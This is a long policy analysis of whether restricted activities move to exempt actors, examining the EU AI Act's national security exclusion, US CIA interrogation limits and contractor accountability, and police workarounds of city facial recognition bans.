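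In the last case, the Act stops covering a system sold for civilian or police work when someone uses it for national security. This follows from the end of the recital, which DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces.

If an intelligence service lent an AI tool to the police, the police would be responsible for a tool they did not build. They would need to know how the company trained and tested it, but the intelligence service may have classified that information. If the police cannot get it, they may have to return the tool to comply with the law.

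The police could instead ask the service to run the searches and pass on the names, much as some American police forces have had others run face recognition searches for them. Under the wording of Article 2(3), the Act should still apply to the service, because searches meant to catch smugglers are not exclusively for national security. But the service could describe the smugglers as a national security threat, and an outside regulator would have trouble checking that claim.

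### Foreign companies and foreign police

Article 2(1)(c) is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running their AI abroad and sending only the results to Europe. It covers providers (the companies that develop or market a system) and deployers (the organisations that use it) outside the EU when the output "is used in the Union". An American firm that uses AI to score job applicants for a French employer is covered even if its software runs only in the United States.

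The third part of Article 2(3) restores the exclusion for security work. If the same firm analysed satellite images solely for the French army, it would be outside the Act.

Article 2(4) separately exempts foreign authorities and international organisations when they use AI under agreements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. Unlike Article 2(3), it requires the foreign country or organisation to provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. A foreign police force could thus run a search that would be subject to the Act if European police ran it. The European officers who act on the result must still follow EU law.

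### Why governments wanted the exclusion

The governments' main argument is that, under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 relies on that article and adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. It also cites the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it.

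The wording's history also includes two cases about communications data, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on October 6, 2020 and summarised in its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020). *Privacy International* concerned a British law that required telecoms companies to send data on their customers' calls and locations to the intelligence agencies in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to retain such data. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because the purpose was national security.

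The Court decided whether EU law applied by asking who was processing the data. A telecoms company that stores or hands over records is processing them, and EU law regulates telecoms companies, so EU law applied even though the orders served national security. According to European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020), the national security exemption covers the activities of intelligence agencies but not those of service providers acting on government orders. The privacy directive at issue does not apply when an agency intercepts communications with its own equipment and imposes no duty on a company.

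The Court still allows states to order bulk retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.

According to Vogiatzoglou, governments responded in 2021 by seeking an exclusion for both public and private actors in a proposed ePrivacy Regulation. The regulation never became law, but the AI Act's exclusion uses almost the same wording.

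### Does the Court's reasoning carry over?

Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with the 2020 case law by ignoring the difference between purely governmental activity and activity that involves companies. On this view, the case law has the rank of the EU treaties and overrides the Act.

This seems too strong. The 2020 cases concerned a directive that already regulated telecoms companies, and the Court refused to let governments remove those companies from it by invoking national security. The AI Act's legislators chose not to regulate certain systems in the first place, and neither judgment required them to regulate those systems. The Act's exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so the Court would probably have to strike down that phrase to apply a test based on who does the work.

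The Court of Justice of the EU could narrow the AI Act's exclusion through the words "exclusively" and "national security", since it interprets security exceptions strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it tied national security to activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. It treated serious crime and the general, permanent risk of disturbances as matters of public security instead, and most smuggling would fall into that category. Vogiatzoglou notes that this distinction is hard to apply in advance, because a company putting a product on the market cannot know how serious or immediate a future threat will be.

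The Court's original test still matters for personal data. The AI Act leaves EU data protection and privacy law in place, and the 2020 judgments still apply to the exemptions in those laws. If a government ordered an airline or phone company to supply records to the border tool, EU law would still cover the company's part, even though the tool was outside the AI Act. This protects people against some unlawful collection and sharing of data, but it does not impose all the testing and documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

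### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. A state that joins does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that, as in the AI Act, it applies whatever type of entity is involved. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

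The two laws differ more over private companies. The AI Act binds them directly unless an exclusion applies. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but each state can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to other companies or take other measures against the risks. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. A bank's credit-scoring system could be subject to the AI Act but have only loose obligations under the convention, while a contractor's system for an intelligence service could fall outside both.

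Some human rights law would still apply to it. The convention requires national security activities to respect international human rights obligations. Vogiatzoglou adds that the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, has no general exclusion for national security. People who find out about an abuse therefore have grounds to challenge it.

### The objections

Critics object most to the breadth of the exclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, complained in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) that states can leave all national security AI out of the Council of Europe's convention. During negotiations on the AI Act, ECNL objected that EU legislators were excluding the contexts in which AI arguably poses the greatest threat to fundamental rights. The constitutional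 argument only partly answers this objection, because it explains why the EU might leave the subject to its members but does not show that each member has adequate rules of its own.

Governments could also stretch "national security" to cover border management or ordinary policing. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a case where governments invoked national security to avoid EU oversight.

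Vogiatzoglou also expects the exclusion to split the market, because suppliers to both police and intelligence services "will have to develop" two versions of a system, one compliant and one not. Recital 24 does not support this. A supplier can sell one compliant version to both customers, and the intelligence service remains free to use it for national security. A second version makes sense only if the service wants something the Act restricts, or if it saves enough money to justify the extra work. Vogiatzoglou doubts that building systems solely to avoid the Act would be profitable, which is a good reason to expect few suppliers to switch to building them.

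### Which duties apply now

Most of the rules that would give police a reason to move work to an intelligence service have not taken effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review lists law enforcement AI among the systems affected.

| Duty | Date |
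|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content | Since August 2, 2026, with a delay to December 2 for marking the output of some existing systems |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Since December 2, 2026 |
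| High-risk systems in listed areas, including law enforcement | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | From August 2, 2028 |

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the August start of the model rules. COBALT, a law firm, stressed that the postponement did not cover all of the transparency duties.

If the police in the example borrowed the border tool today, they would not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, but they would have to check the bans. One ban forbids predicting solely from profiling that a person will commit a crime. A tool that flagged people as likely smugglers from their travel profiles alone could therefore be illegal for the police, but an intelligence service could use a similar method against spies.

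Any evidence of migration would therefore have to come mainly from the original bans, which have applied for 22 months. No well-documented case has emerged of a banned use moving from police to an intelligence service. The closest lead is ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, which reports that states invoke national security to justify AI deployments "in ways that evade regulatory scrutiny". This is a serious allegation, but it could as easily describe existing uses that continued as uses that moved between agencies.

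The high-risk duties may not produce much migration even after December 2027, because police forces can more easily delay them by buying software early. The Omnibus gives systems in service before that date more time, as long as nobody significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030.

The delay gives researchers a year to record which AI tools police use before the high-risk duties begin. They will need sources other than the EU's public database of high-risk systems, because the Act puts law enforcement and border-control entries in a section that only the authorities can see.

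## Interrogation rules, the CIA and contractors

Most AI rules with national security exemptions are too new to show whether work moves to the exempt agencies, but American interrogation rules have a longer history. In 2005 Congress restricted how anyone could question prisoners in military custody, but it did not extend the restriction to the CIA by statute until 2015. Senate investigators reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records, so outsiders can date an exempt agency's actions.

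### Two limits in the 2005 Act

Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act in December 2005, the year after the press published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. The Act sets two limits on interrogation, which do not cover the same prisoners.

Section 1002 limits interrogators to techniques that the Army Field Manual on interrogation authorises and lists when they question anyone in the Defense Department's custody, under its control or in its facilities (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The manual is public and describes approaches such as offering incentives or appealing to a prisoner's pride. Since September 2006 it has expressly prohibited waterboarding, hooding, beatings and mock executions.

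Section 1003 bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone the US government holds, "regardless of nationality or physical location" (United States Code, *Detainee Treatment*, 2017). It therefore protects the CIA's prisoners as well as the Army's. Vice President Dick Cheney had pressed Congress to exempt the CIA, without success.

The ban covers more prisoners than the list does, but it is easier to weaken through interpretation. It defines cruel treatment as whatever three amendments to the US Constitution prohibit, so a lawyer has to decide whether a particular technique is banned. For the CIA, that decision fell to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. In July 2007 the office secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully use several techniques, including prolonged sleep deprivation and slaps. An interrogator bound by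 the manual could not have used them, regardless of how lawyers interpreted the Constitution.

The same month, Bush issued a public order that set standards for the CIA programme. Christopher Anders of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Washington Times (2007) that the text would prohibit all torture and abuse, but he worried about how the administration would interpret it.

The Act also made the ban harder to enforce against individuals. An American official or agent who is sued or prosecuted over the interrogation of a suspected foreign terrorist can argue that the government had authorised the practice as lawful, and that a sensible person would not have known it was unlawful. Relying on a lawyer's advice in good faith counts in the defendant's favour.

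Whether the manual applied depended on who held the prisoner, not on who employed the interrogator. A CIA officer who questioned someone in a military prison had to follow the manual but could use other methods on the same person at a CIA site. In principle, the military could have passed difficult prisoners to the CIA.

### Before and after the Act

Judging by the dates, this happened rarely, if at all. President Bush gave the CIA power to capture and detain suspected terrorists on September 17, 2001. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2024) recounts that two months later he also authorised the defence secretary to detain foreigners. When Congress passed the Act, the CIA had been holding prisoners for more than three years.

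The main source on those prisoners is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). It found that the CIA held at least 119 people and used what the agency called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. The techniques included waterboarding, slamming prisoners against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours.

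| Period | People entering CIA custody |
|---|---|
| Through 2004 | At least 113 |
| 2005 | 4 |
| 2006 | 1 |
| 2007 | 1 |

Bush signed the Act on December 30, 2005, and only two of the 119 known prisoners entered CIA custody after that. Of the 39 prisoners on whom the CIA used the harsher techniques, 38 had been subjected to them by April 2006. This is a case of persistence, because the CIA already had the prisons, the techniques and most of the prisoners before Congress restricted the military to the manual.

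The programme continued, but it was shrinking. The CIA suspended the techniques in late 2005 because of the Act, and again in 2006 after the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. According to The New York Sun's *Bush Revives CIA Terror Interrogation Program*, Congress then let Bush decide by executive order whether the agency could use methods short of torture and other war crimes. The CIA last used the techniques in November 2007 and held no prisoners after April 2008.

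The Act's leakage rate therefore appears close to zero. It might even be negative, since the broader ban made the exempt agency pause. But the committee also attributes the decline to press leaks, other legal worries and foreign governments that no longer wanted CIA prisons on their territory, so we cannot isolate the Act's effect from these figures.

The known transfers between the two agencies also went from the CIA to the military, the opposite of what migration would predict. From early 2005 the CIA tried to persuade the Pentagon to take many of its prisoners, and the Pentagon refused. In September 2006 Bush announced that 14 of them were moving to the military prison at Guantanamo Bay, according to committee chairman Dianne Feinstein (2014) in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*.

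The count of 119 is a minimum. The CIA never compiled a full list, told the public that it had held fewer than 100 people, and kept almost no detailed records at its largest prison in 2002. The count may miss a few handovers after 2005, but it would take many to change the overall pattern.

The CIA did move prisoners to avoid other rules. In late 2001 it concluded that American military bases were the best places to hold its prisoners. But in March 2002, when it was about to capture its first, Abu Zubaydah, it chose a foreign country instead, partly because it would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross if it held him on a military base. In November 2003 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about Guantanamo prisoners' access to American courts, and in early 2004 the CIA responded by moving its own prisoners out of a facility there. The CIA kept custody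 in both cases, so the work did not pass to a different actor, but the agency clearly considered where rules applied when deciding where to hold prisoners. If the 2005 Act had passed in 2002, when the CIA was expanding its programme, it might have produced far more migration.

### The 2008 veto

Congress tried to extend the manual's limits to the CIA through section 327 of the intelligence authorisation bill for 2008, which would have required every intelligence agency to use only the manual's techniques. The House passed the bill in December 2007 and the Senate in February 2008, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (JURIST, *Bush vetoes intelligence bill restricting CIA interrogation tactics*, 2008). Bush vetoed it on March 8. Three days later the House voted 225 to 188 to override the veto, which was not enough.

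In his veto message (White House, 2008), Bush called it "vitally important" for the CIA to keep a separate, classified programme. He argued that the Army had written its manual for nearly three million service members who mostly deal with ordinary enemy soldiers, while the CIA questioned a few terrorists with critical information. The manual is also public, so terrorists could train to resist its methods. He also said the CIA programme had already prevented attacks, including a plot to fly a plane into a Los Angeles skyscraper.

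The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, made the narrower legal argument in the CIA's *Veto of Intelligence Authorization Bill* (2008) that the country did not have to choose between the manual and legalised torture, since the manual does not contain every lawful method. He was right about that. A list of permitted techniques will almost always be narrower than the law, and Congress later accepted that the FBI could use methods outside the manual. But somebody has to decide which unlisted methods are lawful. The CIA's system left this to government lawyers who worked in secret and relied on the agency for facts, and the Senate committee found that the agency had repeatedly given them inaccurate information.

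The committee's findings also weaken the argument that CIA interrogators were specialists who did not need the Army's rules. The two psychologists who designed the techniques had never interrogated anyone, and the agency did not begin training interrogators until more than seven months after it took custody of Abu Zubaydah. It put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge of its largest prison, where a prisoner chained to a concrete floor died of suspected hypothermia in November 2002.

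Whether the techniques worked is still disputed. The committee's staff examined 20 cases the CIA had cited most often as successes, and Feinstein told the Senate that "not a single case holds up". She said that in each one, the information had come from elsewhere, the prisoner's information had played no role, or the plot had posed no real threat. Fortune (2014) reported that the CIA disagreed about 18 of the 20. John Brennan, the CIA's director at the time, said that interrogations of the prisoners did produce useful intelligence. Republicans on the committee published a dissent of more than 100 pages.

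The study also has weaknesses. Its staff interviewed nobody, because a criminal investigation was under way and the CIA would not make its employees take part. They relied on documents and on earlier interviews by the agency's inspector general and oral historians. The Republican vice chairman withdrew his side from the work in 2009, and the final vote to approve the study was 9 to 6. These limits matter more for the findings on effectiveness than for the dates on which prisoners entered CIA custody, because assessing effectiveness involves judging what investigators would have learned anyway.

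Bush's concern that prisoners can prepare for methods published in a manual is harder to dismiss, and neither the 2009 order nor the 2015 statute resolved it. Feinstein answered that interrogators got good intelligence without force by confronting prisoners with facts and building rapport. If so, prisoners who know the methods in advance may still respond to them.

### The order and the statute

Barack Obama extended the manual's limits to the CIA on January 22, 2009, two days after he took office. His Executive Order 13491 took effect immediately and applied to anyone held by an officer, employee or "other agent" of the government in an armed conflict. Obama also ordered the CIA to close its prisons, except places used only for short stays, and required agencies to tell the Red Cross whom they held. Interrogators could no longer rely on the Bush-era Justice Department opinions on interrogation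 law that had let the CIA interpret the general ban so loosely.

The order also set up a task force, partly to study whether the Army's manual suited agencies outside the military. The task force concluded in August 2009 that those agencies needed no separate guidance.

Obama could act this quickly because he needed nobody's agreement, but a later president could undo the order just as easily. Feinstein warned in her foreword to the Senate study that a future president could overturn the interrogation limits "with the stroke of a pen". Trump ended the 2024 AI framework for national security in this way in June 2026, through NSPM-11.

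Congress acted on the warning in 2015, when the Senate voted 78 to 21 to add a version of the limits to the annual defence authorisation bill. Obama vetoed the bill over unrelated spending, but the second version kept the interrogation provision. It became law on November 25 as section 1045, almost seven years after the limits were first imposed by order.

Attaching the limit to a defence bill probably helped. Congress passes one every year, and a president who vetoes it risks holding up military programmes. The 2005 Act was also attached to defence legislation, and Bush signed it despite earlier veto threats. The 2008 limit was in an intelligence bill, which he could reject with less risk.

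| Who holds the prisoner | Ban on cruel treatment (2005) | Manual limit (2005) | Executive Order 13491 (2009) | Section 1045 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Applies | Applies | Manual limit applies | Manual limit applies |
| CIA | Applies | Does not apply | Manual limit applies; CIA prisons banned | Manual limit applies; no ban on CIA prisons |
| FBI and other federal police | Applies | Does not apply | May also use authorised non-coercive methods | Exempt from the manual limit |
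| Foreign government | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In January 2017, soon after Trump first took office, newspapers published a draft executive order titled *Detention and Interrogation of Enemy Combatants*. It would have revoked Obama's order and restored Bush's 2007 order "to the extent permitted by law". Its explanatory statement called the 2015 law a "significant statutory barrier" to restarting the CIA programme. Under the draft, intelligence officials would therefore have recommended what legislation a new programme would need. Trump never signed it. Its drafters evidently thought that the president could cancel Obama's order alone but would need Congress to change the law, though the draft does not show that section 1045 alone prevented a revival.

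The draft also offered a less conspicuous way around the statute by instructing the defence secretary to review the Army's manual and modify it. Because the law relies on the manual, loosening the manual loosens the law, and the 2005 Act had put few conditions on later editions. Congress had anticipated this in 2015 with Section 1045, which requires regular reviews to ensure that the manual's methods do not involve "the use or threat of force" and makes the Pentagon publish any change 30 days before it takes effect. A secretary could still loosen the manual in smaller ways. Critics already object to an appendix that lets interrogators isolate some prisoners and restrict them to four hours of continuous sleep a day.

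Section 1045 put only part of Obama's order into statute. It limits interrogators to the manual's techniques and requires Red Cross access to detainees, but it does not prohibit CIA prisons. That prohibition still depends on the order, which any president can revoke. Searches in early December 2026 found no later order revoking it.

The statute's exemption for federal police is also broader than Obama's. His order let the FBI and similar agencies keep using authorised methods that involve no force, threats or promises. Section 1045 exempts these agencies without that restriction, and it names the Department of Homeland Security among them. They don't have to follow the manual, but the 2005 ban on cruel treatment and the ordinary limits on police questioning still apply to them.

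### Prisoners in foreign hands

The American limits on interrogation all depend on American custody or control. If a foreign intelligence service holds a prisoner and asks the CIA's questions, the Army's interrogation manual probably does not apply. The UN Convention against Torture forbids the United States to send people where they would probably face torture, but it does not require a foreign service to follow the manual's list of techniques.

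The CIA used foreign custody long before 2005. American agents were transferring suspects to other governments in the 1990s. During the programme that the Senate committee studied, CIA headquarters had at least four prisoners put in a host country's jails because they did not meet the agency's own standard for detention, although the host had no reason of its own to hold them. In June 2004 the secretary of state ordered an ambassador to demand that another government give the Red Cross access to all its prisoners. Those prisoners included people it was secretly holding for the CIA. The two psychologists also took part in interrogations of prisoners in foreign custody.

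Under the 2005 Act, these cases are again examples of persistence. The 2009 order is more likely to have caused migration, because it closed the CIA's own prisons but left foreign ones available. Obama's drafters saw this danger and told the task force to examine whether transfers had the effect of "undermining or circumventing" the country's commitments on humane treatment. In August 2009 the task force recommended that the government continue transfers but get stronger assurances from the receiving countries and monitor how they treated prisoners.

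The Senate study has no count of people transferred to foreign services before or after 2009, so nobody can say whether transfers rose when the CIA lost its prisons. There was also little CIA detention for the order to shift to foreign services, since the CIA had held nobody for nine months when Obama signed it.

### Contractors in the CIA's programme

Contractors ran much of the CIA programme. The psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen drew up the list of techniques, used them on some of the most important prisoners and advised on whether those prisoners could withstand more. In 2005 they formed a company, and the CIA soon outsourced nearly all of the programme to it. The contract could have been worth more than $180 million, and the company had received $81 million by the time the CIA ended it in 2009. In 2007 the agency also agreed to cover the company's legal costs and liabilities,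 which later cost the agency more than $1 million.

By 2008 contractors made up 85% of the workforce in the CIA group that led detention and interrogation. The CIA had stopped using the techniques by then, so the figure doesn't show what share of interrogations contractors carried out. It also isn't evidence that work moved to contractors to escape a rule, because the 2005 ban on cruel treatment protects people in government custody whoever employs the interrogator, and the manual limit didn't apply to the CIA's own officers at the agency's prisons either.

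The problem with contractors was how to punish them. A soldier who abuses a prisoner can face a court-martial, but a civilian working for a private company abroad may be outside both military law and most ordinary American criminal law.

### The contractor gap at Abu Ghraib

In 2003 the US government hired CACI, a Virginia-based company, to supply interrogators to the Army at Abu Ghraib. Military investigators concluded that CACI employees had conspired with soldiers to "soften up" prisoners, according to an account by the prisoners' lawyers republished in *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (Isenberg, 2026). The Army court-martialed soldiers who had taken part in the abuse, but prosecutors never charged anyone from CACI.

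One obstacle to prosecuting the CACI interrogators was their contract. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 let federal courts try serious crimes that Pentagon contractors committed abroad, but the Army had hired the interrogators through the Department of the Interior, so on paper they worked for a department the act did not cover. Federal laws against torture and war crimes applied to Americans anywhere, but they covered only the gravest abuse, and violations were hard to prove.

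Congress narrowed the gap in several steps:

- In October 2004 it extended the 2000 Act to contractors of any federal agency whose work supports a Pentagon mission overseas.
- In 2006 it extended military law to civilians who accompany the armed forces in a "contingency operation" such as the one in Iraq. Previously this was possible only in a declared war, and Congress had not declared one since 1942.
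- In 2009 it barred contractors from interrogating prisoners in military custody, though they may still work as interpreters. The defence secretary can waive the ban for up to 60 days.

None of these changes could apply to crimes committed at Abu Ghraib in 2003, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The 2004 amendment still excludes CIA and State Department contractors whose work does not support a Pentagon mission. A bill to cover every agency's contractors, the Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, failed in 2010 and again in the next Congress. The military has rarely used its power to court-martial civilians. Its highest court upheld the conviction of an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter in 2012 but did not decide whether a court-martial could try an American civilian.

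Like the 2005 manual limit, the 2009 ban on contractor interrogators covers military custody but not the CIA. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, announced that year that contractors would no longer conduct interrogations for the agency, but this was a policy that another director could reverse.

### *Al Shimari v. CACI*

With no prosecutions, former prisoners turned to the civil courts. In 2012 a successor to the company that had supplied interpreters at Abu Ghraib paid 71 of the former prisoners $5.28 million. Suhail Al Shimari and other Iraqis sued CACI in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims over breaches of international law in American courts. CACI fought the suit, denying wrongdoing and arguing that the Army, which directed the interrogators' work, was responsible for any abuse. The Army is largely immune from such lawsuits.

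The first jury could not agree. In November 2024, a second jury awarded each of three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million (Fortune, 2024). An appeals court upheld the verdict 2–1 on March 12, 2026, according to Just Security.

The plaintiffs' victory lasted less than six months. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute for violations of international norms. It left room for claims resembling three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The plaintiffs argued that CACI's conduct resembled piracy because the company had committed cruel acts for profit, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of Iraqi law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout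 from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected this argument on August 28 and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

On November 30 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. Their lawyers argue in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that the case meets the conditions the Court left open. The Court takes only a small share of the cases it is asked to hear, and the appeals court rejected the comparison with piracy.

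If the dismissal stands, the contractor gap will be wider for victims than for prosecutors. The 2004 and 2006 laws let the government charge many contractors who abuse prisoners abroad, but do not entitle prisoners to compensation. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows lawsuits over torture, but only against individuals who acted under a foreign government's authority, so it would not cover a company working for the US Army. After *Cisco*, Congress would have to give prisoners like these a right to sue under federal law.

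## City bans on police facial recognition

An American city that bans police facial recognition can bind only its own departments. Police in the next town may keep using the software, and officers in San Francisco and Austin asked outside agencies to run searches for them. These cases are small compared with the CIA's prisons, but they left direct evidence that is rare elsewhere, in emails where an officer covered by a ban asks one who isn't to run a specific search.

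Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. Someone then decides whether any of them is a match. Live facial recognition runs the comparison continuously on video, so it can follow a person around a city.

### What the bans forbid

San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019. The original text, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. The ban therefore also covered results produced elsewhere, but it did not apply to private businesses.

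By the end of 2019, the wording was narrower. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) refers to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this might leave out a search that another police force runs on its own computers. But the ordinance also exempts results a department receives without asking, an exception that would hardly be necessary if outside results were never covered. The city's police department has also said that asking outsiders for searches breaks the ordinance.

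Enforcement is weak. Anyone affected by a violation can sue for a court order against the city, but only after giving the city 30 days to correct the problem. Such an order may do little about a facial recognition search that officers finished months earlier.

Austin's facial recognition ban is one section of *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020), which the city council adopted weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The section bars the city from using facial recognition, or information obtained from it, for criminal investigation, law enforcement or surveillance. The resolution gives instructions to the city manager but creates no penalties or right to sue.

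The bans differ most in how they treat facial recognition results that staff receive without requesting them. The Berkeley Municipal Code's *City Council Approval Requirement*, part of another early Californian ban, requires staff to destroy such results and not use them for any purpose. But it also states that nothing in the chapter limits their use in a criminal investigation, which is the use police would want to make of them.

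| | May police ask outsiders for a search? | May police use a result they did not ask for? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No | Yes, if the department logs it in its annual report |
| Austin | Only in imminent danger, with the city manager's approval and a public report | Only with the city manager's approval and a public report |
| Berkeley | No | Yes, in a criminal investigation; the city must log it |

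### Searches by other agencies

When Pittsburgh passed a ban in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the city's police could still use Pennsylvania's facial recognition system. The police department says it does not use facial recognition. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 such laws.

The first detailed evidence came from MacMillan's (2024) investigation for The Washington Post. He used police emails and other documents, some from public records requests and some from anonymous sources, and a summary that San Francisco police had given the city's supervisors.

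The San Francisco summary lists five requests for facial recognition searches after the 2019 ban. Two officers asked a fusion centre, an office that shares intelligence among police agencies, to help identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City about a stabbing. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and the department had not authorised them. Internal investigators examined all five, but the spokesman would not say whether anyone was disciplined. The city imposed no consequences on the department.

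Austin's officers had more success, receiving at least 13 results from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times to ask for a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and a detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said Austin's robbery unit had recommended him.

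At least some of these searches affected cases. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to one set of pictures, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search identified a 20-year-old as a suspect in an armed robbery. He said he was innocent, while prosecutors pointed to a matching tattoo and clothing. Austin's police department said that neither it nor the city had authorised the searches, and that it would review them for violations.

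Police can also receive facial recognition matches without requesting them. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the city's police commonly sent wanted notices to nearby agencies, which might run the photographs through their own software and send back a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in 2020 the regional fusion centre sent the department a facial recognition lead in a gun case. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. Mike Sena, the centre's director, said that his analysts always pass on leads, for example when they identify a possible murder suspect.

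### Why the emails give no leakage rate

In the Austin emails, a detective whose city had banned facial recognition searches sent one to an officer in a city without a ban. This is strong evidence that individual searches moved, but the emails are not enough to estimate what share of Austin's searches did.

Thirteen is a minimum count, because officers may also have made requests by phone or to other agencies. But the ban may not have caused all 13, since Leander might have volunteered some of the seven unrequested results anyway. The larger problem is that the drop in Austin's own searches is unknown. Thirteen displaced searches would be a leakage rate of 50% if Austin's officers would otherwise have run 26 themselves over the same period, but 1% if they would have run 1,300.

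San Francisco's police department itself supplied the figure of five requests, which seems low for a large city over several years and excludes any leads the department received without asking for them. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, even where it is legal, so a researcher could not reliably work out the total from case files.

### New Orleans and its private cameras

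New Orleans also had a ban but relaxed it in 2022. Police could then use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes if a human operator checked the match before anyone acted on it, according to The Register's *Show us your face* (2025). Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports official figures of 13 uses between October 2022 and July 2023, with five possible identifications, two of them bad matches, and no arrests.

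From early 2023, however, officers were also getting alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, founded in 2009. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on the property of people who pay to take part. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that about 200 of the cameras have live facial recognition, which searches for roughly 250 people on the group's "hot lists". Some are wanted by the police, and Lagarde chose others because he believed they were involved in serious crime. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reports that the software alerted officers through a phone app when it found a possible match.

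eWeek reports that Project NOLA has claimed its facial recognition played a part in 34 arrests. The official count of zero covers only nine months, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the official count left out most of what the police were doing with the technology.

Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts in April 2025 because they might violate the ordinance, a month before The Washington Post revealed them. The department also began to review how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests followed and how often the matches were wrong. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana says the ordinance did not allow live facial recognition from a third party.

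The pause closed only part of the gap. In December 2025 Lagarde said that Project NOLA still searched for state and federal police and still sent the city's police "unsolicited" tips when its cameras spotted a wanted person. A proposed ordinance, number 35,137 according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), would have set reporting rules and authorised police to use the network, but it had not advanced. Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run system, arguing that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". That idea had also stalled, partly because opponents feared federal immigration agents would take over the system.

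This case does not clearly show facial recognition migrating from the police to Project NOLA. Lagarde added live recognition in 2022, the year the city loosened its ban, and says he did so because the cameras produced more video than his staff could search. The reports do not describe police replacing a system of their own with his. However, the ordinance later meant that police had to give up direct alerts, while Project NOLA could keep scanning. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, calls the arrangement a "shell game" that could let police avoid the warrant they would need to track someone continuously themselves.

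### Later changes in San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco kept its ban but loosened the rules around it. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors for approval. Under the city's current Administrative Code, police cameras and drones can be exempt from the whole surveillance chapter, including the facial recognition ban. The separate chapters that govern those devices determine whether the ban still covers software on them.

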